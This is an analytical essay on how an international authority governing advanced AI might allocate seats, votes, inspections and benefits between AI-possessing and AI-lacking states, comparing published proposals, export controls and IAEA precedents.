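Scher and colleagues correctly say that this distribution of power reflects geopolitical reality and that a treaty is easier to change when few parties have to agree. They add that the Council could grow. But if superintelligence could kill everyone, as they believe, Brazilians have as much at stake as Americans. The danger gives Brazil a good reason to accept the ban, but it doesn't explain why only two governments should administer it.

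### A project that sells votes

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, models its proposal on Intelsat, the satellite organisation founded in 1964, where members that invested more had more influence. Members would build AGI in one joint project and agree to stop rival frontier training outside it. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four matter to the chip supply chain. China could buy in later.

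Votes would be proportional to equity, and a simple majority would settle most questions:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% |

The United States could therefore settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the vote, which the founders could reach together with their 67%. The note's summary also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree, so the United States would need the support of five other founders. The draft treaty in the note's appendix leaves out that condition.

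The omission matters because companies could buy equity but not vote. If *n*% of the equity has no vote and is left out of the count, the American share of the vote is 52 ÷ (100 − *n*), which reaches two-thirds when *n* is 22. The 10% set aside for countries in good standing probably carries no vote unless they join, since influence is listed as a benefit of membership. Companies would then need to buy only another 12% for the United States to control major decisions alone. The omission may be a drafting slip, since the note's stated aim is to put real limits on American power in the most important decisions.

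Other safeguards are physical. Each founding country's leaders would have a switch that could shut down the data centres, and decrypting the models would require two-thirds of the founders. New Zealand would have a switch, but India would get one only if the founders changed the rules.

A country that promised not to train frontier models would get restricted access to the project's models, a share of its profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. The project would set aside 10% of its equity for these countries and divide half of that equally among them. With 180 countries, each would get about 0.03% from that half, plus an amount based on population. A seat on the governing board requires more than 1% of the investment, so almost none of these countries would qualify even if their free equity counted.

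The note concedes that its founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends the arrangement as perhaps the only feasible way to stop one nation from making every decision. That argument is fairly strong for Canada or Japan, which would gain real checks on the United States. Nigeria would gain money and some protection, but no more say than if the United States had built AGI alone.

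### UN and Chinese bodies

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, with no more than two from any country, to assess evidence. It also created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all member states can discuss policy. Neither body can inspect a data centre or order a developer to stop, so the leading states give up very little by accepting broad membership.

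China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang presented it as a way to coordinate rules and share AI with developing countries, but the announcement included no voting rule. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 had already called for a stronger voice for developing countries and criticised exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI.

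| Body | Who is inspected | Who or what is exempt | Who holds seats | How votes are counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization (Trager and colleagues) | National regulatory systems | Military and intelligence AI | Frontier states, other states and outside experts | Procedures should respect both kinds of state |
| International AI Agency and Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Frontier developers and large data centres | Smaller training runs and ordinary chips | Silent | Silent |
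| International AI Governance Organization (Christoph) | Large computing facilities | Projects it authorises are exempt from its ban | All member states, companies and civil society | Weighted votes; no vetoes on the Council |
| Superintelligence treaty (Scher and colleagues) | All parties | Training below 10²² operations; approved safe uses, from some limits | The United States and China at first | Consensus, with a veto for each |
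| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Anyone training above 10²⁷ operations outside the project | The joint project, from the ban on frontier training | Countries with over 1% of investment | By equity, 52% American |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Nobody | Does not apply | 40 experts; all UN members | No binding decisions |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (China) | No inspections announced | Does not apply | Interested states | Silent when announced |

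Under these designs, states with equal obligations do not get an equal say. The superintelligence treaty, which distributes duties most evenly, has the narrowest council. The UN's Dialogue includes everyone but imposes no binding obligations.

### How Belfield's chip agreement would work

Belfield's proposal builds on national regulation in which governments would require companies to report very large training runs in advance, assess the risks, protect their models from theft and let independent experts test them. An International AI Agency would turn these rules into common standards and check whether countries followed them, first through published documents and remote monitoring and eventually through visits to data centres. Like the IAEA, it would also help members benefit from the technology.

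The Secure Chips Agreement would enforce the agency's standards by allowing its members to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that complied. A country that did not comply could keep the chips it had, but these would soon be out of date. If it later complied, the members could reconsider.

Belfield takes the idea from Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires safeguards on nuclear exports only when they go to non-nuclear-weapon states. The five nuclear-weapon states can therefore trade with one another without safeguards. Belfield's agreement exempts no class of states, so on paper the United States would have to regulate its companies just as Saudi Arabia would.

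He expects it to need the active participation of only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Reports from six companies would be enough to start a register of chips. Between six and 59 manufacturers make each type of equipment that the nuclear exporters' group controls, while many steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. A buyer refused by these five places would have no other supplier, whereas a buyer refused by one nuclear supplier might find another.

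The exporters would have real duties:

- give each advanced chip an identity number and record every sale and resale
- accept random audits of suppliers, from factories to data centres
- make the last recorded holder answerable if a chip goes missing
- build in security features, such as a way to check where a chip is
- refuse sales to countries that do not meet the standards

Most of these duties are meant to control the customer. One possible feature would make a chip slow down or stop unless an outside party kept renewing its permission to run. An exporter with that power could switch off a hospital's computers in Jakarta as well as a smuggler's, while Indonesia would have no matching power over a data centre in Texas.

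The proposal omits two duties that importers would probably want. Certification would permit a country to buy chips but would not oblige anyone to sell them, so a government could meet every standard and still be refused for political reasons. Non-nuclear-weapon states have long made the same complaint about nuclear exports. Hatz's review describes a similar plan, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", that makes broad sharing of AI's benefits one of three basic commitments.

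The agreement also lacks a convincing penalty for a major exporter that breaks the rules. Taiwan makes most of the chips that American companies design, so if the United States let a company skip its risk assessment, the other members could in theory cut off American access to those chips. But the East Asian allies would be unlikely to try, because they depend on the United States for their defence against China, as Belfield notes when discussing whether allies could build AI without it.

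His chapters on the agency and the agreement don't specify seats or votes. This is a serious gap because someone must find a country compliant before it can buy chips. Exporters would be judging their own customers and competitors if they made that finding. If the agency made it, the result would depend on who sits on its board, as it does at the IAEA.

Belfield admits that critics may say the agreement sets up "an unfair divide", as they have said of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and he names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as countries that might resent it. He replies that American export controls already affect the whole market, and that his scheme would at least show excluded countries how to regain access. The comparison is fair, and a country facing a flat refusal would do better under published conditions, but those conditions look generous because of restrictions that the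 same few governments created.

He thinks China would probably stay outside the agency, at least at first. One of the two leading AI states would then face no inspections, and the agency would mostly inspect countries friendly to the United States.

### An AI board chosen by the IAEA's rule

None of the five designs copies the IAEA's rule for designated seats, which go to the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology, plus one from each area that has none of the ten. Applying that rule to AI would require a ranking of countries. One such ranking is Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which scores countries on research, investment, infrastructure and other measures. The top ten in its 2024 edition were the United States, China, Britain, India, the United Arab Emirates, France, South Korea, Germany, Japan and Singapore.

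Latin America, Eastern Europe and Africa have none of these, so each gets an extra seat. Brazil, Russia and South Africa are plausible choices. The total is thirteen, the same as on the IAEA Board today.

| Area | Designated members | Of these, home to a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| North America | United States | United States |
| Latin America | Brazil | none |
| Western Europe | Britain, France, Germany | none |
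| Eastern Europe | Russia | none |
| Africa | South Africa | none |
| Middle East and South Asia | India, United Arab Emirates | none |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | Singapore | none |
| Far East | China, Japan, South Korea | China |

The last column counts only countries whose own companies make models at or close to the frontier. By that standard, eleven of the thirteen designated seats go to states with no frontier developer. If the other 22 seats are elected as at the IAEA, such states hold 33 of the 35 seats. Counting Britain for Google DeepMind and France for Mistral would lower that to 31.

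The rule would therefore divide power much more evenly than most of the AI proposals would. The United States and China would have one vote each, so together they would need ten more to block a two-thirds decision. American allies would hold many of the other seats, so Washington would have some influence, but far less control than it would with 52% of the votes or a veto. Allocating 35 seats in proportion to Epoch AI's computing shares would instead give the United States 26, China five and all other countries combined four.

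But the even division would mostly benefit rich or large countries. Singapore would have a near-permanent seat, while Kenya would have to wait its turn. Canada, where much of the research behind modern AI began, would have no seat because the IAEA's formula gives North America no elected seats. Taiwan, whose chips the AI industry depends on, could not sit on the board either because it does not belong to the IAEA.

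The list would not be stable. Stanford's next ranking replaced France and Germany in the top ten with Spain and Canada, though Spain is unlikely to have overtaken France in AI within a year. A board that followed the ranking strictly would have to change its privileged members whenever the formula changed. Without the ranking, it would end up choosing them by diplomacy, as the IAEA does.

### Where governments and companies stand

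The two leading AI states have begun to talk but have not agreed on an authority. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of the need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China's account called for AI to remain under human control.

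The American Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this commitment. Compliance with an unwritten promise is hard to inspect, and no third country can hold either government to it.

The talks look more like a first step towards a two-member council than towards a 35-member board. Hatz cites an argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. On that view, the United States and China would first have to agree on what makes AI dangerous to both of them. Shenzhen may show the start of such an understanding. The White House rejected any new global governance structure in September, which suggests an authority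 is still a long way off.

Company leaders have gone further in public. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as adding that the limits could rise as safety measures improve and "as human capabilities grow".

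The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of ten. Perplexity takes little computation to calculate and, unlike training compute, reflects the finished model, but it does not directly measure how dangerous the model is. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

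Downes (2026), commenting on the post in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the plan as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That goes a little too far, since a limit that rises only after an independent body has checked the safeguards could delay a release for years. He would be right if the developers judged their own safeguards.

A ceiling of this kind would reverse the nuclear pattern of obligations. It would bind the leading American and Chinese companies, since only they would come near it, while a start-up in Nairobi would be unaffected. Voice would still be very unequal. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the plan as an agreement among AI labs, so a country without such a lab would have no say.

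Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a "speed limit" on AI the same day. According to Landymore, the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These restraints are real but modest, and Anthropic can drop them at any time.

### What AI-lacking states ask for

In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI examined which countries had joined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the G7's and the OECD's. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States belonged to all seven. Another 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none.

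The figure exaggerates the exclusion somewhat, because several of the initiatives came from clubs with limited membership, and no country can join the G7 by applying. None of the seven initiatives could inspect or punish anyone. But early agreements often supply the text for later ones, and most countries had no part in writing these. The advisory body did not recommend an AI agency with inspectors, though it thought states might need one if the risks grew more serious.

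Developing countries have so far asked mainly for the means to take part in AI. In July 2024, more than 140 states sponsored a China-led General Assembly resolution on helping poorer countries build AI skills and infrastructure. African governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 called for a $60 billion fund for computing, data, training and companies on the continent. Few of these countries have anything that an inspector would want to examine.

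In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, India, South Africa, Ethiopia and Indonesia as well as China and Russia, called for AI governance to be centred on the UN and to represent developing countries. At the same summit, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, warned against AI becoming the privilege of a few countries.

Members of the Non-Aligned Movement already carry the heavier duties under nuclear inspection and resist new ones, whereas most states that lack AI have no international AI duties yet and fear that others will write them. Chip controls could quickly create such duties, since a country that wants a large data centre would have to accept the exporters' conditions.

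China's place in this coalition is awkward because it speaks for developing countries in the UN but also has the world's second-largest share of AI computing power and would have a veto under the superintelligence treaty. China gives up little by supporting equal voice in bodies that have no inspectors. If Washington offered it one of two seats on a council that had them, China might accept and stop supporting equal voice for countries such as Brazil and Ethiopia.

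## Entrenchment: whether an AGI authority would make the divide permanent

A few states could use an AGI authority to protect their lead in AI. Their advantage would then be entrenched, like that of the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The argument that this would happen has five premises:

1. States that possess advanced AI would found the authority.
2. They would write criteria for seats and votes that favour possession.
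3. They could block amendments to those criteria.
4. The authority would restrict the chips, models or training runs that other states need to catch up.
5. A lead in AI compounds, because advanced AI helps its owners build better AI, whereas a nuclear arsenal does not build the next one.

A weak voice alone would not keep a state from the technology. Japan has no special rights under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it built one of the world's largest nuclear industries. Restrictions on catching up, combined with a compounding lead, would make the exclusion last.

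### Who would write the rules

The United States and China would have to be among the founders, because an authority without them would have little to inspect. Other states could also be founders. Forethought suggests that other democracies form a coalition before they approach Washington, and says they could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, close their markets to American AI, forbid their citizens to work on American projects, or build a rival "Airbus for AGI". The Netherlands could credibly threaten to withhold the machines, but Kenya has no comparable threat. The likely founders are therefore the states with leading AI and a few that the AI industry depends on.

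Founding states usually write rules that favour themselves, but they could allocate seats by criteria other than possession of advanced AI. The IAEA's rule for designated seats, applied to AI, would give most of those seats to states without a leading developer. Some published AI plans favour possession far more. One proposes a two-member council, and another gives the United States 52% of the votes. A relative test such as "most advanced" at least lets newcomers in, unlike a list of named states or a cut-off date.

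Whether the founders could block amendments depends on the drafting. If amendments need the agreement of both the United States and China, either can keep the original rules forever. The IAEA's designated members have no such power, yet the 1999 amendment has still not taken effect, mainly because ordinary members have not got round to accepting it. So an AI authority could fail to change its founding rules even if nobody had a veto. This would be a bigger problem than it is at the IAEA, because a list of leading AI states can go out of date within a few years.

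### American and Chinese export controls

Some barriers to catching up exist even without an AGI authority. The newest American one took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Commerce Department says it imposed the requirement because buyers there might divert the chips.

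The requirement does not apply if the final user has its headquarters or parent company in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the shipment. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips to Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company has to ask a foreign government for one, though it may well get it.

The rule also closes a gap that let Chinese companies rent chips they were not allowed to buy. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that sales to third-party data centres abroad will face much closer scrutiny. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers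 it handles, and the limit equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running at full speed, those chips would take about five months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the point at which EU law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities.

American policy has also been hard to predict. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers for buying chips and controlled exports of some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it. Brazil had no vote on any of these policies, though anyone can comment on the latest one until 19 January 2027.

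On 16 October 2026, China published its own draft controls, which would add 40 technologies to its export catalogue, 23 of them in AI. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-run Global Times, reports that the draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents that serve defence, core government work or key information infrastructure. Few foreign buyers could have expected to get these anyway. The draft also covers design technology for stacked AI chips, which matters more to a country trying to build an AI industry.

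AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft catalogue covers the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology, but not online access to them through a programming interface. It also exempts technology that developers have already released as open source. The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Although the catalogue is still a draft, exporters have had to register some transfers in advance since the day it appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

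The American and Chinese controls have a similar effect on countries like Indonesia. An Indonesian company can use an American firm's data centre or pay to query a Chinese model, but will find it harder to own the chips or run the most sensitive models itself. Nuclear suppliers have long offered a similar deal, selling reactor fuel while discouraging customers from enriching uranium.

### Cheaper training and open-weight models

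Such controls delay other countries more than they exclude them, because training a model of any given ability takes less and less computing. If the requirement falls threefold each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a country with 1/*k* of the computing needed to train a leading model today could match that model after log₃ *k* years. Export controls that halve a country's computing would then delay it by seven or eight months, and controls that cut its computing to a tenth would delay it by about two years.

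But the country would match only today's leading model, and by then the leaders will have built better ones. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue, so a country could keep improving and still never catch up.

An authority could turn this delay into a permanent bar, even if its founders did not intend it, because it would have to keep lowering its limit on training. If it cut the limit by a factor of three each year, the limit would fall as fast as the computing a country needed to catch up. The country would never legally reach the level the leaders had reached before the limit existed.

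How unfair this is depends on whether the leaders also have to stop training. The superintelligence treaty would require them to stop, so they would keep their existing models but get no further ahead. Forethought's joint project would continue training while everyone else stopped, so its members' lead would grow. Belfield's chip agreement would restrict other countries least, since a country that met the standards would qualify to buy the most advanced chips.

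Open-weight models are the other main reason to doubt that exclusion would last. Anyone can download them, and the best ones, which are Chinese, trail the leading public models by some months. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that they are one of the most practical ways for poorer countries to get AI of their own, because somebody else has already paid for the training. Gomes also cites Stanford figures showing that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

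But as Gomes also points out, a country that can run a model cheaply still can't train one. It depends on foreign companies to keep releasing new models, and a Chinese company might stop if its government told it to or if it could earn more by charging for them. The gap of some months also compares open models only with other publicly released ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites the forecaster Peter Wildeford's point that AI companies use stronger, unreleased models internally. The real gap is therefore larger, though outsiders cannot say by how much.

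Smugglers also get around the controls. By December 2025 American prosecutors had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips in under a year. At around $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, or about seven times the new American limit on renting to Chinese customers. Smuggling helps determined governments and companies catch up, but a university in Ghana is unlikely to get its chips this way.

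### Does a lead in AI compound?

A nuclear arsenal gives its owner little help in building a better one, and its value levels off as it grows. Pakistan has far fewer warheads than the United States, but enough to deter India. A latecomer to nuclear weapons can therefore get most of the benefit without catching up. But if AI speeds up AI research, a latecomer to AGI may fall further behind each year.

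The best public evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI development comes from METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI models can do. Its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

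The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when they include models from other labs. The table shows what these figures would mean for a leader that starts six months ahead of a follower that continues at the old pace. If the leader moves at *s* times that pace, its lead after *t* months is 6 + (*s* − 1)*t* months of progress at the old pace.

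| Leader's pace | Lead after one year | Lead after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times the old pace | 7 months | 8 months |
| 1.4 times | 11 months | 16 months |
| 2 times | 18 months | 30 months |
| 2.9 times | 29 months | 52 months |

The follower may speed up too. METR studied only Anthropic, so its report doesn't show that rivals are slower, and a follower with good open-weight models can use AI in its own research. If both moved twice as fast, the follower would close the same gap in ability in three months instead of six.

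Whether a follower can speed up depends heavily on chips. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Models improve through more training compute and better methods. If compute growth has not changed, better methods must account for all of the acceleration. For example, if compute and methods used to contribute equally, methods must now improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its study and writes in her own name.

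Finding better methods takes researchers and experiments, and experiments need chips. In Cotra's simple model the two count equally, so output rises with the square root of each. So without more chips for experiments, AI must multiply researchers' work by four to nine to make methods improve two to three times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, so Cotra guesses the figure is now about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve.

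The same square root limits what a poorer country could do with a downloaded model. With the same AI as Anthropic and equally good researchers, but a hundredth of the chips for experiments, it would discover new methods at a tenth of the speed. It could copy published methods, but leading companies publish fewer of their best ideas. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers".

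In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organisations will set the pace at which it changes society. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

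Those rejections do not refute METR's finding, because an AI that cannot write a good paper alone can still make a team of researchers much faster. But METR's evidence comes largely from tasks with clear answers, so the acceleration may be smaller in messier work. Kapoor and colleagues are more persuasive about how much a lead matters. If hospitals take five years to reorganise around a new model, a country that gets the model a year late loses little. Their argument is less reassuring for cyberattacks or weapons, where a small group can use a new ability without waiting for the rest of society to adapt.

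A lead in AI probably compounds for now, at least for companies with very many chips. Nobody knows how long that will last. If it continues, the timing of an authority's rules matters a lot, because a restriction that sets a country back six months in 2026 could set it back much more in 2028.

### The world without an authority

An authority would make the divide worse only if the divide would be smaller without one, which is doubtful. Without an authority, the United States and China can still restrict exports and keep racing. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was doubling its pace while its head, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. Even a company that says it wants a slowdown is unlikely to stop while its competitors continue.

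In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) responds to complaints about inequality by asking "compared to what?" If the United States nationalised AI development, 95.8% of the world's people would have no ownership or influence, even if every American had an equal share. Bostrom would rather let people and governments everywhere buy shares in AI companies. He estimates a Gini coefficient (0 when everyone has the same, 1 when one person has everything) of 0.96 for the American project and 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership.

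Both numbers describe extreme inequality, and the second measures wealth more than control. Bostrom's example allows three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If founders held just 1% of the shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held the lowest class, the founders would have 91% of the votes, so a pension fund in Chile could share in the profits without any real say.

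A badly controlled superintelligence or an AI-designed weapon would also endanger states that lack advanced AI. Suppose an authority would reduce the chance of a disaster by *d*, and a disaster would do harm *L* to such a state. Without the authority, the state would have a chance *q* of developing advanced AI itself, which would be worth *V* to it. The state gains from an authority that completely bans it from catching up if *dL* is greater than *qV*. If *d* is 5%, *L* is 100 and *V* is 20, it gains if *q* is below 25%.

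These numbers are only illustrative, but they show which countries have the most to lose. Chad has almost no chance of building advanced AI, so it gives up almost nothing. South Korea and India might have a real chance, so they have more reason to object, as West Germany and Japan did to nuclear inspection in the 1960s.

| | No authority | Run by the United States and China | Shared control |
|---|---|---|---|
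| Who restricts other states | Each of the two, through its own export rules | The two together | Members, by vote |
| The gap | Widens if the lead compounds | Stops widening if both halt frontier training | Could narrow if members share chips and models |
| Danger from a race | Highest | Lower while the two cooperate | Lower only if both join |
| Main risk for AI-lacking states | No say in decisions about shared dangers | The two agree to keep newcomers out | The leaders refuse, or members cannot agree |

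For most states that lack AI, an authority run by two powers would probably be better than none, provided that it limited its founders. If the founders kept training models while stopping everyone else, it could easily be worse than none, because it would add a legal barrier without ending the race. The Cold War superpowers' cooperation against new nuclear states suggests that the United States and China may find it easier to agree on keeping others out than on restraining themselves.

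Shared control would be fairer, but it is less likely. Forethought thinks a project led by the UN would be more legitimate than one led by a coalition of democracies, but it prefers the coalition because a UN project would be less feasible and more vulnerable to stalemate in the Security Council. Bostrom adds that international organisations are often slow and that none of them runs a leading AI project. This is a good reason not to have 190 governments build AGI together, but a weaker reason not to have them supervise it, since the IAEA inspects nuclear power stations without running them.

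### Inspecting the AI-possessing states first

The authority could begin its inspections in the United States and China and move on to other countries only when they had something to inspect. This would correct the IAEA system's most obvious inequality, the scarcity of inspections in the five nuclear-weapon states. The most dangerous AI work happens in the leading companies, so inspectors in San Francisco and Hangzhou would find out much more than inspectors in Nairobi. The objection that inspections in the nuclear-weapon states would verify nothing therefore does not apply to AI.

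Powerful states would object that inspectors might steal or leak secrets. METR's visit to Anthropic shows that a company can let outsiders see a lot, though the visit fell far short of an inspection. Anthropic gave METR internal performance data and access to staff, but it could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR could disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing information. This arrangement resembles a nuclear-weapon state's voluntary offer more than comprehensive safeguards, because the inspected party set the terms.

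An authority could adopt METR's right to disclose redactions but take away the companies' right to refuse entry. Inspectors would publish their conclusions and keep the technical evidence confidential. States that lack AI could not check that evidence and would have to trust the inspectors, so they would need some of their own nationals on the teams. The United States and China would each want to limit the other's nationals, and they might accept inspection only if both had to open their laboratories on the same day.

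### Recalculated seats and double majorities

Automatic recalculation would address the IAEA's failure to adjust its Board as its membership grew. A published formula would redistribute the seats, say every two years, without an amendment. It would also replace unexplained designations by the Board, such as the one that replaced Belgium with the Netherlands.

The choice of formula could do harm. If computing power earned seats, governments would have a reason to buy more chips, and the authority would reward the race it was supposed to slow. The leading states have most of the chips, so they might like such a formula and would refuse one based on the number of member states, which would help poorer countries more. A sensible compromise would recalculate both kinds of seat separately and fix the proportion between them. This would keep the board small enough to work and prevent any country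 from keeping a privileged seat after it had fallen behind.

Under a double majority, a decision needs the support of most AI-possessing states and most AI-lacking ones. In the Iran votes of 2005 and 2006, the designated members could have overridden a united Non-Aligned Movement. A double majority would have removed this weakness, though both resolutions would still have passed given how governments actually voted.

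Rich countries have accepted a rule like this before. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, the parties can tighten controls on a chemical by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. They adopted that rule in 1990, when they needed China and India to join.

The drawback is that either group could cause a deadlock. The AI-lacking states could hold up inspections until they got more money, and the AI-possessing states could block an order to stop a dangerous training run, which may take only months. The founders could avoid the worst of this by making training above the limit illegal unless both groups approved it, so that a deadlock would leave the restriction in place. The United States would probably resist this more than any other part of the plan, because it would give dozens of countries a collective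 veto over American companies.

### Expiry dates and newcomers

An end date for the founders' privileges would give states that lack AI the kind of leverage that non-nuclear-weapon states gave up in 1995, when they made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent. Forethought proposes an interim agreement that members would replace within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

The history of Intelsat, Forethought's model for international AGI governance, suggests that interim agreements can keep unequal voting power from becoming permanent. The United States began with about 61% of the votes under interim agreements in 1964. Permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and limited any one member to 40%. By then other countries were carrying much more of the satellite traffic, which gave them more bargaining power.

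AI-lacking states might have less to bargain with after five years of AGI than before it, especially if the leaders' advantage had been compounding. An earlier date for the talks would suit them better, perhaps a fixed three or four years after the authority opened. They would also need to specify what happens if the talks fail. If the whole agreement expired, so would the limits on American and Chinese companies, which would hurt everyone else. Instead, the privileged seats should become elected ones while the limits stay in force. The founders would object that they could not plan around such a deadline, and they might refuse to join or might leave before it arrived.

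The authority would also need a rule for a state that develops leading AI later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no equivalent rule for states that acquire nuclear weapons later, so India's access to nuclear trade came to depend on a special exemption, which Pakistan could not get.

A better rule would let any state apply to train models above the limit. If it accepted the same inspections and security standards as the United States and China, it would get the same rights. A state that crossed the limit in secret would get none of these rights. The chance to apply would also reduce the incentive to work in secret. Gomes argues that when governments restrict AI without offering a supervised alternative, developers turn to smuggled chips and move to places that nobody monitors.

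The strongest objection to an open rule is that every new developer adds to the risk of an accident or theft, as Nye argued about new nuclear states. But if a type of AI is too dangerous for South Korea to build under inspection, it is probably too dangerous for the United States as well, and the answer would be to ban it for both. An open rule would also take away the leading states' freedom to reward their friends, which gives them a less principled reason to refuse it.

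### Enforceable benefit-sharing

Nobody can enforce the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of help with peaceful nuclear technology. The IAEA pays for most of its technical assistance from voluntary contributions, but funds safeguards mainly from its regular budget. Developing countries have complained about this for decades. An AGI authority could repeat the mistake if it enforced its limits strictly but left the promised benefits to the founders' goodwill.

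The form of the benefit determines how easily the founders could take it back. Countries in good standing with Forethought's project would get cheap but restricted access to its models over the internet. A clinic in Malawi could find this useful, but the project could end it overnight. Computing power inside the country would be harder to take back. Bostrom notes that a government could, as a last resort, seize data centres on its territory if the United States broke its promises. But seizing them would achieve little if the chips needed regular permission from their exporter to keep working, as they could under some proposals for controlling chips.

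Giving countries the models themselves would be the hardest benefit to withdraw and the most dangerous. Gomes cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that users can remove a model's safeguards in minutes with a few dozen training examples. He suggests building checks into the chips instead, so countries could run models freely while the hardware recorded or limited dangerous uses. Engineers have not yet shown that such checks would work on a large scale, and millions of older chips don't have them.

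A more practical scheme would require each founder to deposit money and computing time with the authority in advance every year, in proportion to its own use of computing. A founder that fell behind would lose its vote, as an IAEA member does when it owes two years of dues. A country that believed it had been wrongly denied its share could go to an independent tribunal. The founders could afford the deposits, but they would lose leverage. Washington can now offer chips to a government that cooperates and withhold them from one that does not, and it would have to give up some of that power to make the promise credible.
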